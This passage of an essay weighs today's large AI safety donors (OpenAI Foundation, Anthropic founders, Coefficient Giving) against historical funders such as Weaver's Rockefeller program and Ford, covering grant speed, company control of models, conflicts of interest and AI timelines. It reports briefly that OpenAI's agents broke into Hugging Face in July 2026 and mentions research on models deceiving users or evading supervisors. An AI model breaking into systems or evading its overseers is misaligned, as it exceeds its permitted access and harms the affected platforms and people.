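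Eric Gilliam, who writes about the history of research funding, addressed these donors the same month in his newsletter, FreakTakes. He called Warren Weaver the best scientific philanthropist of all time and urged the OpenAI Foundation to look for several people like him. Each would take one very young field, stay with it for years and spend most of a large budget on it. Gilliam thinks foundations rarely do this because they lack courage and trust. He also thinks most people who tried it would get impatient, scared or fired before they had results.

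Gilliam relies on two shaky figures, the 80 percent of Weaver's budget that supposedly went to molecular biology and the 15 Nobel laureates out of 18. Weaver picked a broad area and spread his risk within it through many small grants, contrary to Gilliam's claim that he did next to no diversification. Weaver also declined to build up biophysics, the subject that most needed someone to create jobs in it.

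Ford's behavioral sciences program is an awkward case for this advice. Bernard Berelson had a young field, a large budget and, until 1956, a president who protected him, yet he later called several of his projects failures. Gilliam could fairly answer that Berelson was less able than Weaver, but a donor would have to judge that before choosing someone to run a program.

Gilliam concedes in his notes that Weaver depended on scientists such as Max Delbrück to recruit young people, and that $1 billion a year might be enough to diversify in cheaper subjects like social science. The new fields he suggests mostly involve biology instruments and practical experiments, such as test sites for construction. None of them is AI safety, so his essay is about how to spend money from AI.

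### How much of the money is for AI safety

| Donor | Wealth or pledge | Giving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | About $41 million in 2025, with over $1 billion planned for the year from mid-2026 |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public | Mostly still to come |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of the company, about $75 billion at the same price | Announced in October 2026 |
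| Coefficient Giving | Mostly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | Over $1 billion in 2025 and about $2 billion in 2026 |

Most of this wealth is on paper. The OpenAI Foundation had just $14 million at the start of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A corporate restructuring that year left it with OpenAI equity and rights to more shares. Pollard (2026) explains in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe."

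Ransohoff's 10 percent a year therefore looks optimistic. The OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion is 0.6 percent of its assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. *$1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a charity expecting superintelligent AI soon should plan to spend everything quickly. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, partly defended slow donors, telling Pollard that giving away large sums is hard.

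Not all of the money is meant for AI safety either. The OpenAI Foundation's first $100 million in science grants went to the life sciences. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces another $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, which can spend it as they like. The foundation's program closest to AI safety, AI resilience, also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under this program in mid-2026, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*.

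Anthropic's new fund may do even less for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund could make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out from AI. The company's founders and employees will make their own choices about giving. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts historically large increases in AI safety funding, which seems likely given how many of these donors worry about AI safety.

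Ford has also returned to the subject, though with different interests. In October 2025, it and nine other foundations announced Humanity AI, a coalition with $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, labor, culture and security. That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety alone in 2026.

### Coefficient Giving's bigger, faster grants

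Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Ford's whole behavioral sciences program cost between $300 million and $525 million in today's money, depending on which total one accepts.

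The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, for research on alignment, or how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. That would have paid for about 310 of Weaver's typical three-year grants. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that Coefficient Giving helped start, is due to get more than $70 million over two years.

Decisions have become much quicker. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the funder, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had $10 million for an institute meant to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

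Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its impact, which supports Gilliam's view that good officers are scarcer than money. But Weaver and his colleagues spent years visiting laboratories to place fairly small sums. An officer who places tens of millions of dollars in a few weeks can't learn as much about each recipient, and may repeat Ford's 1950 mistake of sending Berkeley a check before anyone there had a plan. Coefficient Giving has avoided the worst version of that mistake by making its big grants to named leaders and to groups it already knew.

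### Research inside the companies

A chemist studying proteins in the 1930s needed a laboratory and a grant, but a researcher who wants to know whether the newest AI model deceives its users needs access to the model. Before release, the company that built the model decides who gets that access. Testing a large model can also take more computing power than a university can afford.

The companies do much of the safety research themselves. Anthropic says it keeps work on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in-house because this work has commercial value as well as public benefit. OpenAI co-founder Zaremba writes that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in the safety of their models. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that donors once gave hundreds of millions of dollars to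 AI research, largely at universities, and that corporate and venture capital money now far exceeds those gifts.

This difference is smaller than it looks. Industry also outspent the foundations between the wars, but the foundations could still have a large effect because they paid for the academic science that industry neglected. AI companies neglect some things too, especially independent checks on their own work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked outsiders to investigate, and Redwood was one of two main groups it chose. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in an interview that Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

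Still, the investigators had access because OpenAI invited them, whereas Standard Oil could not have stopped Weaver's biochemists from studying proteins. Outside researchers can work with models that anyone may download, and many safety questions don't require the newest system. But the questions that worry funders most are about the most capable models, and outsiders need the companies' cooperation to study those.

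The companies also compete with charities for staff. EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, has lost employees to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for three or four times their pay. The companies' demand for researchers makes field-building easier in one respect, because young AI safety researchers have several rich employers to choose from, whereas the older foundations often had trouble finding universities that would employ the people they trained. However, a donor who pays for training may only be supplying the companies with employees. That might reduce the danger if the researchers make the companies more careful, but it doesn't build an independent field.

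Companies have also begun funding outsiders. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes an OpenAI fellowship whose priorities include the oversight of AI agents and dangerous kinds of misuse. Google, Microsoft and Meta also support outside researchers, on a wider range of subjects. So a donor today can't assume, as Weaver nearly could, that a good scientist without a grant has no other way to fund the work.

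### Grants that could cost the donor money

Like the OpenAI Foundation today, the Ford Foundation in the early 1950s held most of its wealth in one company's stock. But the Ford Foundation funded research on voters, foreign languages and nuclear weapons, and the findings hardly affected the value of Ford Motor's shares. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund research on whether models like OpenAI's are safe. If a grantee's discovery led to a strict new law and reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose almost $17 billion, more than sixteen times what it planned to spend in the coming year.

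After the outcry over its 1914 study of industrial relations, the Rockefeller Foundation avoided economic and social questions for years. AI donors can't do the same, because AI is the subject they want to study.

The OpenAI Foundation has a power that could partly offset this conflict of interest. It can appoint OpenAI's board, as Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, whereas the Ford Foundation's shares carried no votes. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If the board acts on warnings like his, it could do more for safety than a large grants program. None of the three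 older foundations had that sort of power over the people building nuclear weapons. But using it would also reduce the OpenAI Foundation's wealth, at least for a while.

The other large donors have similar ties. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson cited by Pollard. That removes the most obvious conflict, but a charity that holds the shares still has more to give when Anthropic does well.

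Having several donors helps somewhat, because a researcher whose work offends OpenAI can apply to Coefficient Giving. Berger told Smith that his organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." It directed more than $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2025, according to Stanford PACS. This is healthier than getting most of the money from one funder, as Georgetown's CSET did.

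But many of these donors would become poorer together if AI shares fell. Share prices can fall for reasons other than slower AI progress, such as high interest rates, so funding to study the models could shrink while the models kept improving. The link to share prices is arguably convenient, because donors have more money when AI is advancing quickly and the risks are presumably growing too.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

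If safety research has commercial value, as Anthropic believes, a donor who pays for it may also help companies build more powerful AI sooner. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano, Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive) and several colleagues published an influential version of this method. People repeatedly choose the better of two attempts by a system at a task. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to produce attempts that the second model rates highly.

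The method lets people teach an AI system a goal they can't write down, and teaching such goals is a central problem in AI safety. It also helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell.

The Rockefeller Foundation was similarly surprised when the cyclotron it had paid for proved useful for making an atomic bomb. Afterwards it mostly avoided experimental physics. A funder of AI safety can't avoid the technology that might be dangerous, because the research has to deal with it. Arms control is a more encouraging comparison, since a better understanding of treaties didn't improve warheads. Work on AI governance and investigations of accidents are mostly similar in this respect.

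Technical research does carry this risk, but its size depends on what would have happened without the research. The companies badly wanted their chatbots to be useful and would probably have found some way to train them on people's preferences within a few years. In that case, the 2017 paper sped up commercial AI a little and gave safety researchers an early start on a method they needed to understand. A donor can also reduce the risk by favoring work with less commercial appeal, such as looking for ways a model might evade its supervisors. The drawback is that companies are less likely to adopt a safety method that doesn't improve their products.

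### Decades against months

Almost thirty years passed between Weaver's first grants and Europe's first institutes of molecular biology. AI is changing much faster than biology did. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

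A typical Weaver grant lasted three years. That is enough time for ten doublings, which would multiply 27 hours by about a thousand, to roughly 13 years of full-time work. The trend may well end sooner, and software tasks with checkable answers are easier for AI than much scientific work. Even so, a three-year plan is hard to write in this field, because the systems a project set out to study could be obsolete before its first annual report.

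Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted AI capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. He thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. If either forecast is right, a program that needs twenty years to produce a discipline is far too slow. Zaremba likewise contrasts AI with older technologies, writing that societies took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe.

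The older foundations sometimes got quick results, as with the 1958 summer school at RAND. Weaver moved faster than a founder of new departments could have, because he worked with scientists who already had jobs and skills. Tsimerman's institute takes much the same approach with mathematicians, but it has to overcome the reluctance to change subjects that Kyle Myers measured among medical researchers. Coefficient Giving can offer far more money than Weaver could, and mathematicians who think AI may soon transform their own field may need less persuading.

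Slow training programs are the precedents weakened most. The funders discussed here don't argue it directly, but one can infer that if AI does research itself, a new researcher will be less valuable by the time the training ends. A donor with $500,000 could support a doctoral student who begins in 2027 and does independent work from 2032, or buy computing time for an experienced team in 2027. Ford's fellowships for area specialists were a good investment because a person who learned Russian in 1954 was still useful in 1984. Nobody can be confident that a skill in AI research will keep its value for even five years.

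This argument has limits. It would be unwise to rely entirely on the AI systems under study to decide which questions matter and whether their answers are correct. Governments will need people who understand the subject, whoever does the research. The forecasts could also be wrong, and a field that had stopped training people would then have too few researchers.

In response, Coefficient Giving has one team working on what to do if AI transforms the world within a few years, while its other teams, organized by subject, cover a range of possible dates. It also argues that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan. That is a good reason to start new organizations early, but a weaker one for spending $1 billion in a year, since a group that can't yet find good people gains little from a bigger budget.

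### Success that nobody can see

Neither a funder nor a prize committee can count the catastrophes a safety program has prevented. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI "have aged really well." The events of 2026 show that his colleagues were right to expect trouble from AI agents, but they don't show that the grants reduced the danger.

Arms control centers also had difficulty measuring their results, and some of their admirers resorted to listing the famous people who had worked there. A few results were easier to measure, such as the number of Soviet warheads dismantled or the number of nuclear weapons left in the world.

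AI safety has some measures of this kind. A funder can check whether companies adopted a test its grantees invented, or whether they fixed a fault outsiders found. OpenAI's decision to call in Redwood is useful evidence because OpenAI had a serious problem and could have asked someone else. But a company may adopt tests that don't catch the dangerous behavior, just as governments sometimes signed treaties that left the most dangerous weapons in place.

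### Who could take over

The American government came to spend far more on molecular biology than the foundation had. In the one case with clear figures, public money for AI safety is still small compared with private giving.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* puts the project's total resources at more than £27 million, or about $36 million, and reports that the first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. Coefficient Giving committed nearly ten times as much in August 2026 alone, though the project is only one part of the institute's work, so this doesn't compare whole budgets. Even in this government program, about a fifth of the money came from OpenAI, which said it would have no influence over which projects the institute chose.

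Berger told Smith that government AI institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have struggled to keep their staff. He expects a different kind of handover, in which regulators could later hire people who built up their expertise at organizations like Redwood. Columbia's Russian Institute similarly trained students who went into government. Agencies would not have to take over Coefficient Giving's grants, but governments would have to pay enough to attract people whom AI companies also want.

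The American government now looks like an unreliable successor. The Trump White House has sharply criticized effective altruism, the movement many AI safety donors come from, according to Olson. After what happened to Title VI in 2025 and 2026, a funder should not treat an appropriation as guaranteed. Britain's institute may be more reliable, but its Alignment Project would have to grow many times over to replace Coefficient Giving.

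New private donors could take over much sooner. Tuna and Moskovitz are approaching the rate of giving needed to spend their fortune within their planned period, according to Stanford PACS, and other donors are joining them. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than half in 2025. But Anthropic's founders and employees are the most likely source of much larger sums, and relying on them could make the field more dependent on the AI industry. New donors might also bring few new ideas about what to fund. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has already hired a Coefficient Giving officer to lead its work on AI and disease.

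Fourth, AI users could pay for some of the work without noticing. Zaremba mentions Underwriters Laboratories, an independent body that tests electrical products. Manufacturers pay for such tests and pass the cost on to customers. If governments or insurers demanded independent tests of AI models, the testers could fund themselves with fees instead of grants. They would then depend on the companies' money, but a company required by law to buy tests couldn't simply stop buying them when it disliked a result. Fees would fund much less basic alignment research, because it has no obvious customer until it works.

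### Which differences matter most

The difference in speed weakens the comparison most. Nearly everything that people admire in the older programs took ten years or more to appear, while OpenAI's forecast of automated research leaves about a year and a half. A funder who believes that forecast can still learn from how Weaver found people, but can learn little from how fields matured. If automation takes twenty years instead, speed becomes one of the less important differences.

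The companies' control over models and computing power ranks second, and would rank first if the timetable were slower. It limits what outsiders can study, no matter how patient or generous their donors are, and none of the older foundations faced anything quite like it. The donors' financial stake in AI ranks third. It is a more serious problem than the Ford Foundation's dependence on car shares, but rival donors and the OpenAI Foundation's power over its company could offset part of it.

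The lack of a successor funder matters less, because Ford and Sloan also left fields without a reliable one. The risk of speeding up AI should affect which projects a donor chooses, but it has little bearing on whether fellowships or centers are good ways to support them. The lack of visible successes matters least, because arms control had the same problem and the Nobel Prizes were never good evidence of what Rockefeller's money had changed.
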